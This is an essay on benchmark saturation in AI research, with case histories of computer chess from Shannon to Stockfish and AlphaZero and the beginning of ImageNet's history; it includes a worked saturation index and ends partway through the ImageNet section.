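# Benchmark saturation and the direction of AI research

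## Headline tests, saturation, and what can follow it

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or software bugs to repair, and the score is usually the share a system gets right. Some contests serve the same purpose without a fixed list of questions, such as a chess match against the world champion or a conversation in which a judge guesses whether the other party is human. A headline test is a benchmark or contest that the public, funders and researchers treat as the mark of success in a field.

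As AI systems improve, the best of them eventually score about as high as a headline test allows, and the differences between their scores become hard to distinguish from noise. Researchers call this saturation. By then, people have usually built grants, careers and a shared idea of the field's purpose around the test. What happens to these afterwards has varied across chess, image recognition and language models, and people who study AI disagree about the general pattern.

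### How a dataset becomes the test that counts

Most benchmarks start as ordinary datasets. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of competitive testing in machine learning, describes the usual path. A team picks a dataset, often because it is easily available, and the team's model does well and is cited. Later teams then have to report results on the same data to show that their own model is better. The dataset can become a benchmark without anyone deciding that it is a good measure of the task.

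In an early case from the 1960s, two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits by hand, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, which Highleyman mailed out for the cost of reproduction and shipping. He described the set as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". The set still proved useful. A published method had recorded 78.4% accuracy at reading hand-printed characters, but it got 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on their cards.

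Two decades later the US government turned this habit into a system. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace it to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which in 1985 had a small budget for speech recognition and doubted the field's promises. Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed a competition in which the grant would go to whoever transcribed the most words correctly from recordings that no entrant had heard, and everyone had to share their methods. In the first round, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN, of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, with five more teams invited, it won easily, which more or less settled years of argument over which approach was better.

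Companies now choose many of the headline tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Only one developer highlighted each of 63.2% of these benchmarks. The most popular, a set of American school mathematics competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Few tests become headline tests, and quality seems to have little to do with which ones do. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with the published literature. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

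### Why a test steers research as well as measuring it

In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vanessa Parli describes a benchmark as "essentially a goal for the AI system to hit". DARPA's scheme tied funding to such goals. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result, meaning the best score so far, later became a near-requirement for acceptance at the major machine-learning conferences. They argue that this makes small improvements to a proven method the prudent choice for researchers who need papers, a point that the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) takes up.

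Benchmarks also steer research through what their scores leave out. In the 1990s, machine-learning papers often printed learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so reward methods that learn from little data. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced them, which removed a reason to work on methods that need less data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) raise the same worry, that one dominant test favours whatever methods happen to suit its quirks. *The Benchmark Lottery* warns that the choice of tasks can hold back whole classes of model.

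There is also a good case for benchmarks. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that "they shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". His main example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, which supported real improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade despite intense competition over its scores. Koch and Peterson would accept much of this. They hold that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because it let outsiders set its agenda. Their complaint is that other approaches faded while everyone chased accuracy. That loss is hard to measure, since nobody can observe the results of research that did not take place.

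### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines "saturated", a term that was used loosely until recently. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice. The ceiling is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. ImageNet scores show the kind of slowdown that occurs near a ceiling. According to Stanford HAI, the best system in 2021 labelled 91% of the images correctly, and the best in 2022 improved on that by 0.1 percentage points.

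Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models score about the same but well below the ceiling. Stagnation can end, and Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) conference slides on the work give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract grid puzzles on which models had similar scores until a change in how developers built models ended the plateau. While a plateau lasts, stagnation can be hard to tell from saturation, because good estimates of a test's ceiling and noise are rare.

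Reaching human level is different from saturation, which concerns whether a test can still rank models. On the Visual Question Answering Challenge, which asks open-ended questions about pictures, the best model in the 2023 Stanford figures scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%, leaving plenty of room for models to outscore one another above the human baseline. Chess is the clearest example, since programs kept getting stronger long after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Defining saturation by human baselines is also difficult because nobody has measured them for many tests, and the methods vary for the rest.

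A cruder rule, used in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80% accuracy. By that standard, nearly every pre-2025 reasoning benchmark in the paper's sample was saturated. The rule is easy to apply, but it would also count a test as saturated if the best model scored 82% and the fifth-best 60%, even though that test could still be used to rank models.

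### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it using only the number of questions, n, and the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, as fractions.

It begins by shrinking the test. Benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the raw figures the giants would look precise enough to separate almost any two models. So they replace n with an effective size, its square root:

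m = n^0.5

Next comes the noise. A model that gets a fraction s of its answers right would get a slightly different fraction on another batch of similar questions, and the usual estimate of that wobble is √(s(1 − s)/m). For the gap between two models the two wobbles combine:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

The gap divided by this standard error gives a signal-to-noise ratio, and the index S falls from 1 towards 0 as the ratio grows:

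R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

They label values of 0.9 and above as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and anything smaller as very low.

For a test with 400 questions, m is 20. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the gap is 2 percentage points and the standard error is about 9. R is then 0.22 and S is 0.95. If the fifth model scores only 80%, R rises to 1.11 and S drops to 0.29. The table adds two variations on the first case.

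| Best and fifth score | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 20 | 9.0 points | 0.22 | 0.95 | very high |
| 92% and 80% | 20 | 10.8 points | 1.11 | 0.29 | low |
| 92% and 90% | 400 | 2.0 points | 0.99 | 0.38 | moderate |
| 30% and 28% | 20 | 14.3 points | 0.14 | 0.98 | very high |

The third row has the same models and scores as the first, but all 400 questions count, as they would in a textbook comparison of two proportions. That change alone lowers the label from very high to moderate, so whether the test looks worn out depends on a modelling choice. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root of the test size to the full size, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same label. When they used the top three models instead of the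 top five, 48.3% kept the same label. The ranking is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the labels are much less so, and the study's headline count of 29 of 60 language benchmarks at high or very high saturation depends on the labels.

The last row shows another limit. Five models bunched around 30% get a higher index than five bunched around 90%, because the formula has no term for the ceiling and uses the best score so far instead. On its own, a high S establishes only that the leaders are close together. To call that saturation and not stagnation, someone has to look at how high the scores are and how good the answer key is. The formula also assumes that each score is an average over questions. Ratings from head-to-head play, as in chess or Go, need a different estimate of the noise, so for those games "meeting the test" has to mean something simpler, such as beating the human champion.

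### Three sequels and their signs

Once a test is saturated, work on the problem behind it may slow. Money and people may also move to other problems (reallocation), or the field may treat the problem as solved while weaknesses the test never measured remain (complacency). All three can happen at once, in different groups or even in the same one.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, launched the Netflix Prize, offering $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It released 100 million ratings, and about 40,000 teams formed. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the target in June 2009 and won the money. Orr and Kang recount that Netflix never put the winning system to use. The system combined 104 algorithms, and the company's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running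 it. By then Netflix had also begun streaming, so it could see what people actually watched, and predicting star ratings mattered less. Netflix avoided becoming complacent about the result because its engineers measured the gain for themselves before building anything.

Signs of a slowdown include a sponsor ending its funding without replacing it, research groups breaking up, fewer papers on the problem, and the lack of a harder test. Flat scores are weak evidence of a slowdown, because a saturated test cannot register further improvement. A slowdown is not always bad. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself, and that if the test was a valid measure of a clearly defined ability, the plateau may mean that the work is finished.

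Reallocation of research effort shows in where staff go, what they publish on and which tests they build next. A harder test of the same ability suggests that researchers have stayed with the problem, while a test of a different ability suggests that they have left it. Company announcements are a quick way to look for such shifts, and the catalogue by Baack and colleagues shows a clear one. Among the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 14 mathematics tests date from 2024 and only 8 from 2025, while all 12 tests of strategic planning, which matters for autonomous AI agents, date from 2025. Tests published late in the year had little time to catch on, which probably exaggerates the fall in mathematics tests. But the share of announcements that mentioned mathematics, coding or general knowledge also fell during the year, while mentions of agent abilities rose.

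A missing score is weaker evidence of saturation. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and leading models had already come close to the maximum score on both. But *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that a developer may drop a test because of cost or marketing.

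Complacency is the hardest to catch as it happens, because its main sign is a failure found after the field has moved on. One earlier hint is that people keep quoting a score after others have shown the test to be faulty, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Another is a mismatch between scores and ordinary use. Parli remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but still gave its users wrong answers. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a test with known validity problems as the worst case, because it "creates false confidence" that a question about capability is settled.

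### A breakthrough on a test is not its saturation

People often say that a test "fell" without specifying whether they mean a breakthrough or saturation. A breakthrough is a sudden jump in the best score, while saturation is the later state in which the leading systems bunch together near the top. The two are close to opposites on the index, because a breakthrough usually puts one system far ahead of the fifth-best and pushes S towards zero.

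Breakthroughs and saturation may also have opposite effects on research. A breakthrough is evidence that a method works, which gives funders and students a reason to enter the field. Once a benchmark is saturated, it no longer shows progress, so people whose careers depend on visible progress have a reason to look for another. Breakthroughs are also hard to schedule. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found that gains on many tasks came in unforeseen bursts.

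The best-documented influx followed AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Neural networks had a poor reputation at the time. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark "to start changing minds". Koch and Peterson's publication counts show the number of papers on neural networks rising sharply from 2013, while the number on rival methods stayed flat.

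Careers shifted in the same direction. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each year, they scored how closely a researcher's new papers resembled the old ones, from 0 to 100. After 2013, researchers who scored ten points higher tended to rank about two percentiles lower in citations, though they also published more papers. Researchers with the most past success adapted more slowly. The penalty is small, and the statistical model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in citation rank, so the result describes a slight shift in what the field rewarded more than a rule about individuals. The measure also cannot separate a change of problem from a change of method, since a researcher who applied neural networks to an old problem counts as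 having moved.

The timing matters more than the size of the effect. AlexNet was a breakthrough in 2012, when ImageNet was far from saturated, and scores kept rising for years. Treating 2012 as the year ImageNet was "met" therefore credits saturation with an influx of money and people that a breakthrough caused.

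## Chess, 1950 to 2024: the sponsor leaves and the programs keep improving

On 11 May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue met the best-known test in computer chess by beating Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game match. Many AI researchers had lost interest in chess years earlier. IBM gave it up within months of the match, but other programs kept getting stronger for decades.

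### Why chess became AI's test

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) gives his reasons for choosing the game. Its moves and goal are exact, and it is "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult". Most people also thought that chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. In 1973 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and William Chase wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

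Checkers and Go have exact rules too, and Ensmenger's explanation for why chess won out is mostly social. Many early programmers played it. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, which gave researchers a large stock of data. Chess also had a numerical measure of skill. The Elo system, which the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960, gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player whose rating is D points above an opponent's should on average score

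E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

A chess programmer could therefore show a number that went up every few years, while researchers working on language or logical deduction had nothing comparable. Competitions added publicity. Six programs met in New York in 1970 for the first American computer championship, and a world championship followed in Stockholm in 1974. Researchers also used matches to answer critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old, AI researchers arranged a game between him and MIT's program MacHack, which won easily. Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, so the result had no bearing on the argument, but it attracted publicity. In 1980 the computer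 scientist Edward Fredkin gave the field a clear goal by offering $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

In 1965, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended the computer time he spent on chess by calling the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study as a convenient substitute for more complicated animals. The physicists at his institute were not convinced, and he eventually lost the directorship because of their complaints.

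### How a program chooses a move

Chess involves no luck and no hidden information, so a computer could in principle list every continuation to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move. But Ensmenger's averages of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game imply more than 10^130 lines of play, far too many to list. A program therefore looks ahead a limited number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and estimates how good the resulting positions are. The simplest estimate counts material, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White.

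The minimax rule turns these scores into a choice. It assumes that White always heads for the highest score and Black for the lowest. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What Black will allow |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +4 | +1 |
| B | −2, +6, +5 | −2 |
| C | +2, 0, +7 | 0 |

Minimax picks A. Move C could lead to the best position in the table, at +7, but Black would never allow it. In a deeper tree, the program repeats the same step at every level, working back from the last positions to the current one.

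Alpha-beta pruning, which several people seem to have invented independently in the 1950s, gets the same answer with less work. Examining move A shows that White can be sure of at least +1. Black's first reply to B leads to −2, which already makes B worse than A, so the program skips Black's other two replies. With C it has to look at two replies before it finds the 0 that rules the move out. In total it scores six positions instead of nine. In larger trees it also keeps track of the lowest score that Black can be sure of, and the names alpha and beta refer to these two bounds.

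The saving depends on how early the program tries the good moves. If there are b legal moves at each ply and the program looks an even number of plies, d, ahead, a full search scores b^d positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1, which is five in the example above. In chess, a full search to 12 plies with 38 moves at each would cover about 9 × 10^18 positions, which would take nearly 3,000 years at 100 million positions a second. With perfect ordering, the program needs to score only 6 billion positions, which takes a minute. Deep Blue's designers gave figures close to this in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (Scientific American, 1996). They said the machine searched something like 20 billion positions for a move, which let it see everything up to 12 plies ahead and follow some lines further.

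A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position. If Black can take White's queen one ply after the search stops, the material count still includes the queen. Programmers call this the horizon effect and reduce it by following captures and other forcing moves until the position settles before they score it.

### What faster computers bought

Ensmenger writes that the performance of minimax programs scaled linearly with processing power, which greatly understates the computing power that progress required. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 38, so a computer ten times faster searches only a little more than one ply deeper.

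*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured how computing power affected chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power they used grew about a hundred-millionfold over that period. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of about 242 Elo points, enough to score 80% against the slower version. Deep Blue's team had planned its hardware on a similar rule of thumb, 200 points for each tenfold gain in speed. Because computers got faster at a fairly constant percentage rate, chess ratings rose in a fairly straight line, and programmers could promise sponsors steady improvement, which few other AI researchers could do.

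Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in playing strength to computing power and only 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. That split probably overstates hardware's contribution, because hardware and software improved together over the same decades, and a statistical fit to one upward trend cannot easily separate them. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. If so, better software alone could have replaced an enormous amount of Deep Blue's hardware. The study doesn't change the main point, that a minimax program got better whenever its owner bought a faster machine.

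### The critics, and when they left

Shannon called search that examines every move a Type A strategy and expected it to be slow and weak. He preferred a Type B strategy, in which the program considers only promising moves, as human masters do. Early Type B programs relied on forward pruning, which discards moves that look bad, whereas alpha-beta discards only moves that provably cannot matter. Around 1969 leading programmers gave up forward pruning because it sometimes discarded good moves, and their programs improved. Chess 4.0, a minimax program with alpha-beta pruning, won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, and Type B programs almost disappeared.

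John McCarthy, a founder of AI whose own program had played Kronrod's in the 1960s, thought that this was a scientific loss. He said so in *AI as Sport*, a book review that Science published in 1997, less than a month after Kasparov's defeat. (Orr and Kang's 2024 history has the same title.) McCarthy listed mechanisms that people use in chess and that computers would need for harder problems, including forward pruning, analogy and dividing a position into parts. An early Soviet program used analogy to reject a move if a similar move had failed in a parallel position, whereas the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times. People also think about parts of the board separately, such as the king's side and the queen's side. McCarthy argued that if chess were played on a board 8 squares by 32, humans would play almost as well as they do on a normal board, but programs that treat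 the position as a whole could not search deeply.

John McCarthy wrote that chess research had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to compete on ideas.

McCarthy's review came out after the match, but dissatisfaction with computer chess was much older. He recalled explaining to a DARPA manager in the 1970s how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support. In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer, a chess programmer, and Mikhail Donskoy wrote of a "fall from grace", and thought it unfortunate that computer chess had received an idea as powerful as minimax so early.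 Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher, argued in his 1990 article *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that AI should turn from games to machines that deal with the physical world. Ensmenger cites further work from 1991 that treated chess as a dead end. Even Deep Blue's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Scientific American in 1996 that "This chess project is not AI".

So Deep Blue's victory cannot have caused all of the move away from chess. The prospect of victory may have had some influence, since its predecessor, Deep Thought, had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 and programs' ratings were clearly rising. But the critics mostly objected to the method, and they would have done so even if Kasparov had won. It is harder to establish how many people left, because Ensmenger relies on what prominent researchers wrote and gives no count of people, papers or grants.

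The same gap weakens Ensmenger's stronger claim that minimax chess overshadowed other problems and techniques across AI. There is good evidence that chess programmers converged on a single method, but little that people studying language or vision changed course because of it. McCarthy's narrower complaint is easier to defend. He pointed out that several researchers had used chess to study reasoning without caring about tournaments, and the tournament community ignored their work. Barbara Liskov, for example, showed that chess books teach certain endgames less as a procedure for winning than as a way of telling whether one position is better than another.

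No one can test whether the neglected ideas would have worked if programmers had pursued them in the 1970s. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said in 1996 that the techniques that tried to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". McCarthy conceded that dropping forward pruning made the programs better. Hoane's colleague Murray Campbell later said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that the hardware of the time could not support large neural networks and that machine learning for games was too primitive to help much. On this account, chess programmers chose minimax because nothing else worked yet. McCarthy could answer that nothing else was likely to work while all the effort went into speed.

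In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott defended the machine on different grounds. A year earlier, he had told students that computers were many years from challenging the best humans. He agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent in the usual sense, but he rejected the complaint that it just searched blindly. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not intelligent, and that the brain's individual neurons have no more insight than Deep Blue's chips. He called the machine "a little bit" intelligent and thought that AI would advance as chess had, through many small improvements. This defence answers people who denied that the machine showed any intelligence, but it does not address McCarthy's concern about whether the techniques would carry over to other problems.

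The argument was still going on that summer, when AI researchers held a workshop on the significance of the match. Its proceedings, AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), include the papers "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

### Deep Blue, and what IBM did next

Deep Blue began as a side project by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, among them Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu. IBM hired the two in 1989. Campbell recalls that the company wanted to know whether the best players had something that computers could not match for the foreseeable future. Their team's machine combined 30 general-purpose processors with 480 custom chips that generated and scored chess positions. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in February 1996. The team then roughly doubled its speed, taught the chips to recognise more kinds of position and brought in grandmasters to look for weaknesses.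 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, searching up to 200 million positions a second.

By the statistical standards now applied to benchmarks, the result was weak evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player. It won two games, lost one and drew three, a score of 58%, and with so few games the standard error is about 14 percentage points. Campbell had expected a draw and a rematch. The match met the test because everyone had agreed in advance what would count, but only later matches settled who was stronger.

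Kasparov asked for a rematch and IBM refused. In September 1997 the company announced that it was ending the project. A spokesperson explained, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on" (Keene, 1997, *Blue funk*). Campbell gave a similar reason twenty years later, saying that the team had shown a computer could beat the world champion and "it was time to move on to other important research areas".

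A less flattering explanation is that IBM had the headline it wanted, and a rematch could only have spoiled it. McCarthy suspected that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. But the plan to stop predated the victory. In the 1996 interview, three weeks after Deep Blue lost, Tan said that the team was using chess to learn how to apply many processors to one problem, and that it would stop when chess had no more to teach about that. An IBM public relations manager was in the room, so this was also the company's line. Still, Tan expected a gradual transition, and the end was abrupt. Deep Blue never played in public again. Ensmenger writes that IBM took the machine apart immediately, while Keene reported that IBM had set it to analysing financial and medical data.

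IBM's money moved to other uses of large computers. In May 1999 the company founded the Deep Computing Institute, which ESJ's *IBM’s Deep Computing Institute Combines Best of Both Worlds* (1999) described as a $29 million initiative to bring academics and industry together on hard business and scientific problems. Its methods included optimisation, simulation and pattern matching. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, presents the institute, along with advances in drug development and financial modelling, as a product of what the company learned from chess. It gives no details that would let an outsider check how much any of these owed to Deep Blue. But the $29 million suggests that IBM remained interested in the kind of computing Deep Blue had advertised.

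According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the company had also been looking for a new match between human and machine since 1997. In 2006 David Ferrucci, an IBM researcher, proposed building a computer to win Jeopardy!, an American television quiz whose clues are full of wordplay and cover almost any subject. His team of more than two dozen people worked on it for five years. Their system, Watson, ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue, gathered evidence for the candidate answers and buzzed in only if its confidence was high enough. In February 2011 it beat the two most successful contestants in the show's history, winning $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600. It still made mistakes a human contestant would be unlikely to make, such as answering Toronto in a category called "US Cities".

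Watson used very little of Deep Blue's technique. It learned from large collections of text, whereas Deep Blue had relied on search and on rules that its designers wrote by hand. IBM kept the format of a televised contest against famous champions. The move from chess to Jeopardy! is a clear example of reallocation, because the company replaced a test it had passed with a test of a different ability. It left the problem of playing better chess to others.

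### Who kept improving the programs

The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) organised the World Computer Chess Championship until its final edition in 2024. When it ended the series, the ICGA estimated that the best programs had improved from about 1600 Elo in 1974 to about 3600 in 2024. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives the leading program of 2011 a rating of about 3200 and describes progress since the mid-1960s as strikingly linear.

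| Year | Rating of the best programs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1600 | ICGA |
| 1997 | about 2800 | Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov, whose rating was about 2800 |
| 2011 | 3200 | *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* |
| 2021 | 3547 | Thompson and colleagues |
| 2024 | 3600 | ICGA |

On these figures, programs gained about 50 points a year before 1997 and about 30 a year afterwards. The slowdown may not be real. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with custom chips, well ahead of any program that ran on an ordinary machine, so 1997 is an unusually high starting point. The later ratings also come from games that programs play against each other, so they are only loosely comparable with human ratings. The figures do show that programs kept improving. By 2021 the best program was rated 665 points above the highest human rating ever reached, which implies that the highest-rated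 player in history would score about 2% against it.

These gains came from commercial developers, hobbyists and volunteers, whose software ran on ordinary hardware. In November 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on a dual-core processor, searching about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. Open-source programs later took the lead, above all Stockfish, whose contributors write the code without a corporate sponsor and lend their own computers for testing. By the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023, its usual challenger in the finals of the main online tournaments was another open-source program, Leela Chess Zero.

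### AlphaZero and the question of a second act

Geneticists first used fruit flies to map chromosomes. When that became routine, they began using the flies to study how genes vary across populations. "Computer chess had no such second act", Ensmenger wrote in 2011. Six years later, the AI company DeepMind took methods its researchers had developed on Go and tried them on chess.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, a program that knew only the rules. Its core is a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search explores moves that the network rates highly, with some preference for moves it has not yet tried much, and arrives at improved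 move probabilities, π. AlphaZero played games against itself in this way and compared the predictions with the final results, z. Training adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found, and the last keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next round of games. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games.

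AlphaZero played Stockfish in a match of 100 games, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller evaluation that gave both sides three hours a game instead of one minute a move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, a lead of only about 50 Elo points, half of what the first match implied. Stockfish's developers have claimed gains of up to 46 and 50 points for single new versions of their program, so in playing strength alone, AlphaZero's lead was about the size of one such upgrade.

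AlphaZero was most notable for its method. In the 2017 match it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues noted that this kind of selective search was close to what Shannon had originally proposed, the Type B approach he described almost seventy years earlier. AlphaZero also achieved part of what McCarthy wanted, since it ignored unpromising moves and could apply what it had learned from one position to others like it. But it did not economise on computing as McCarthy had hoped, because its efficiency during play depended on a huge amount of computation in training.

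The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, with almost no changes. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. Kasparov (2018) wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that the chess fruit fly was "back under the microscope".

This partly counts against Ensmenger. Chess did have a further scientific use, but it was to test an idea developed in work on another game. Decades of work on chess had produced an opponent strong enough to be a convincing benchmark. The break with the chess community was also incomplete. Matthew Lai, one of the AlphaZero researchers, had written a master's thesis in 2015 on a program that taught itself to evaluate chess positions.

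At the time, it was uncertain how widely the method would apply beyond games. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported that researchers were struggling to apply such systems elsewhere, and DeepMind conceded in its announcement that systems that master one skill often fail when the task changes slightly. Campbell, who had left chess in 1997, commented on AlphaZero in *Science*, and Fortune (2018) reported that he thought AI researchers needed "a new generation of games" for their next challenges.

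AlphaZero had a lasting effect on chess programs. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, follows its approach. In 2024 the Stockfish developers removed the last handwritten evaluation rules, so that only neural networks score positions. Stockfish still searches far more positions than AlphaZero did, so the strongest engine today combines extensive search with neural-network evaluation.

### The last championship

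The institutions of computer chess long outlived IBM's interest. Enthusiasts had founded the International Computer Chess Association in 1977 to promote AI research on chess. In 2002 it became the International Computer Games Association and widened its competitions and conferences to cover many other games. When Jonathan Schaeffer, co-author of the 1989 complaint about minimax, became its president in 2019, its membership was falling and its bank account was shrinking. *ICGA General Meeting*, his 2024 report to members, described these as the critical problems he faced. The 2020 championship was cancelled because of the pandemic, but moving other events online brought in more entrants and steadied the accounts.

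The association held its 28th and last World Computer Chess Championship in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024, with Google DeepMind among the sponsors. The organisers explained that no human could beat the top programs any more and that "making them stronger has no real research value". *Many quests* (Winands, 2024), an editorial for the association's journal, described two quests that had ended: defeating the human champion, achieved in 1997, and then pursuing superhuman play. Solving chess, which means proving the result with perfect play on both sides, remains an open problem and may take a long time.

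The results fit the organisers' view. Nine programs entered and three shared the title. The top seven drew 18 of the 21 games they played against one another, which suggests the tournament was close to saturation.

Stockfish's team did not enter, however, and its own tests can still distinguish strong programs. The tests count results over many pairs of games, in which two versions play the same opening twice with colours reversed. Against version 17, Stockfish 18 won four times as many pairs as it lost, a gain of up to 46 Elo points. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 more. Its network had trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

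## ImageNet, 2009 to 2017 and after: image recognition passes its test

From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet's creators ran an annual contest on part of their collection of labelled photographs, and the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. The organizers, mostly university researchers, closed the contest when they thought its main task was done, whereas in chess one company had paid for the best-known machine and could stop when it liked. Other researchers in computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images, still use the photographs.

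### The photographs and the five guesses

Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Most of her colleagues were looking for better algorithms, but she thought no algorithm could learn to recognise objects in general from the small image collections then in use. The most popular collection covered only twenty kinds of object (Li and Krishna, 2022, *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*).

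Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and searched the internet for pictures of each. Li and Deng (2017) calculate in *Where have we been?* that checking the pictures would have taken one person about 19 years, assuming 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures per category, three people's checks for every picture, and a rate of two pictures a second. The team instead used Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and about 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted the pictures.

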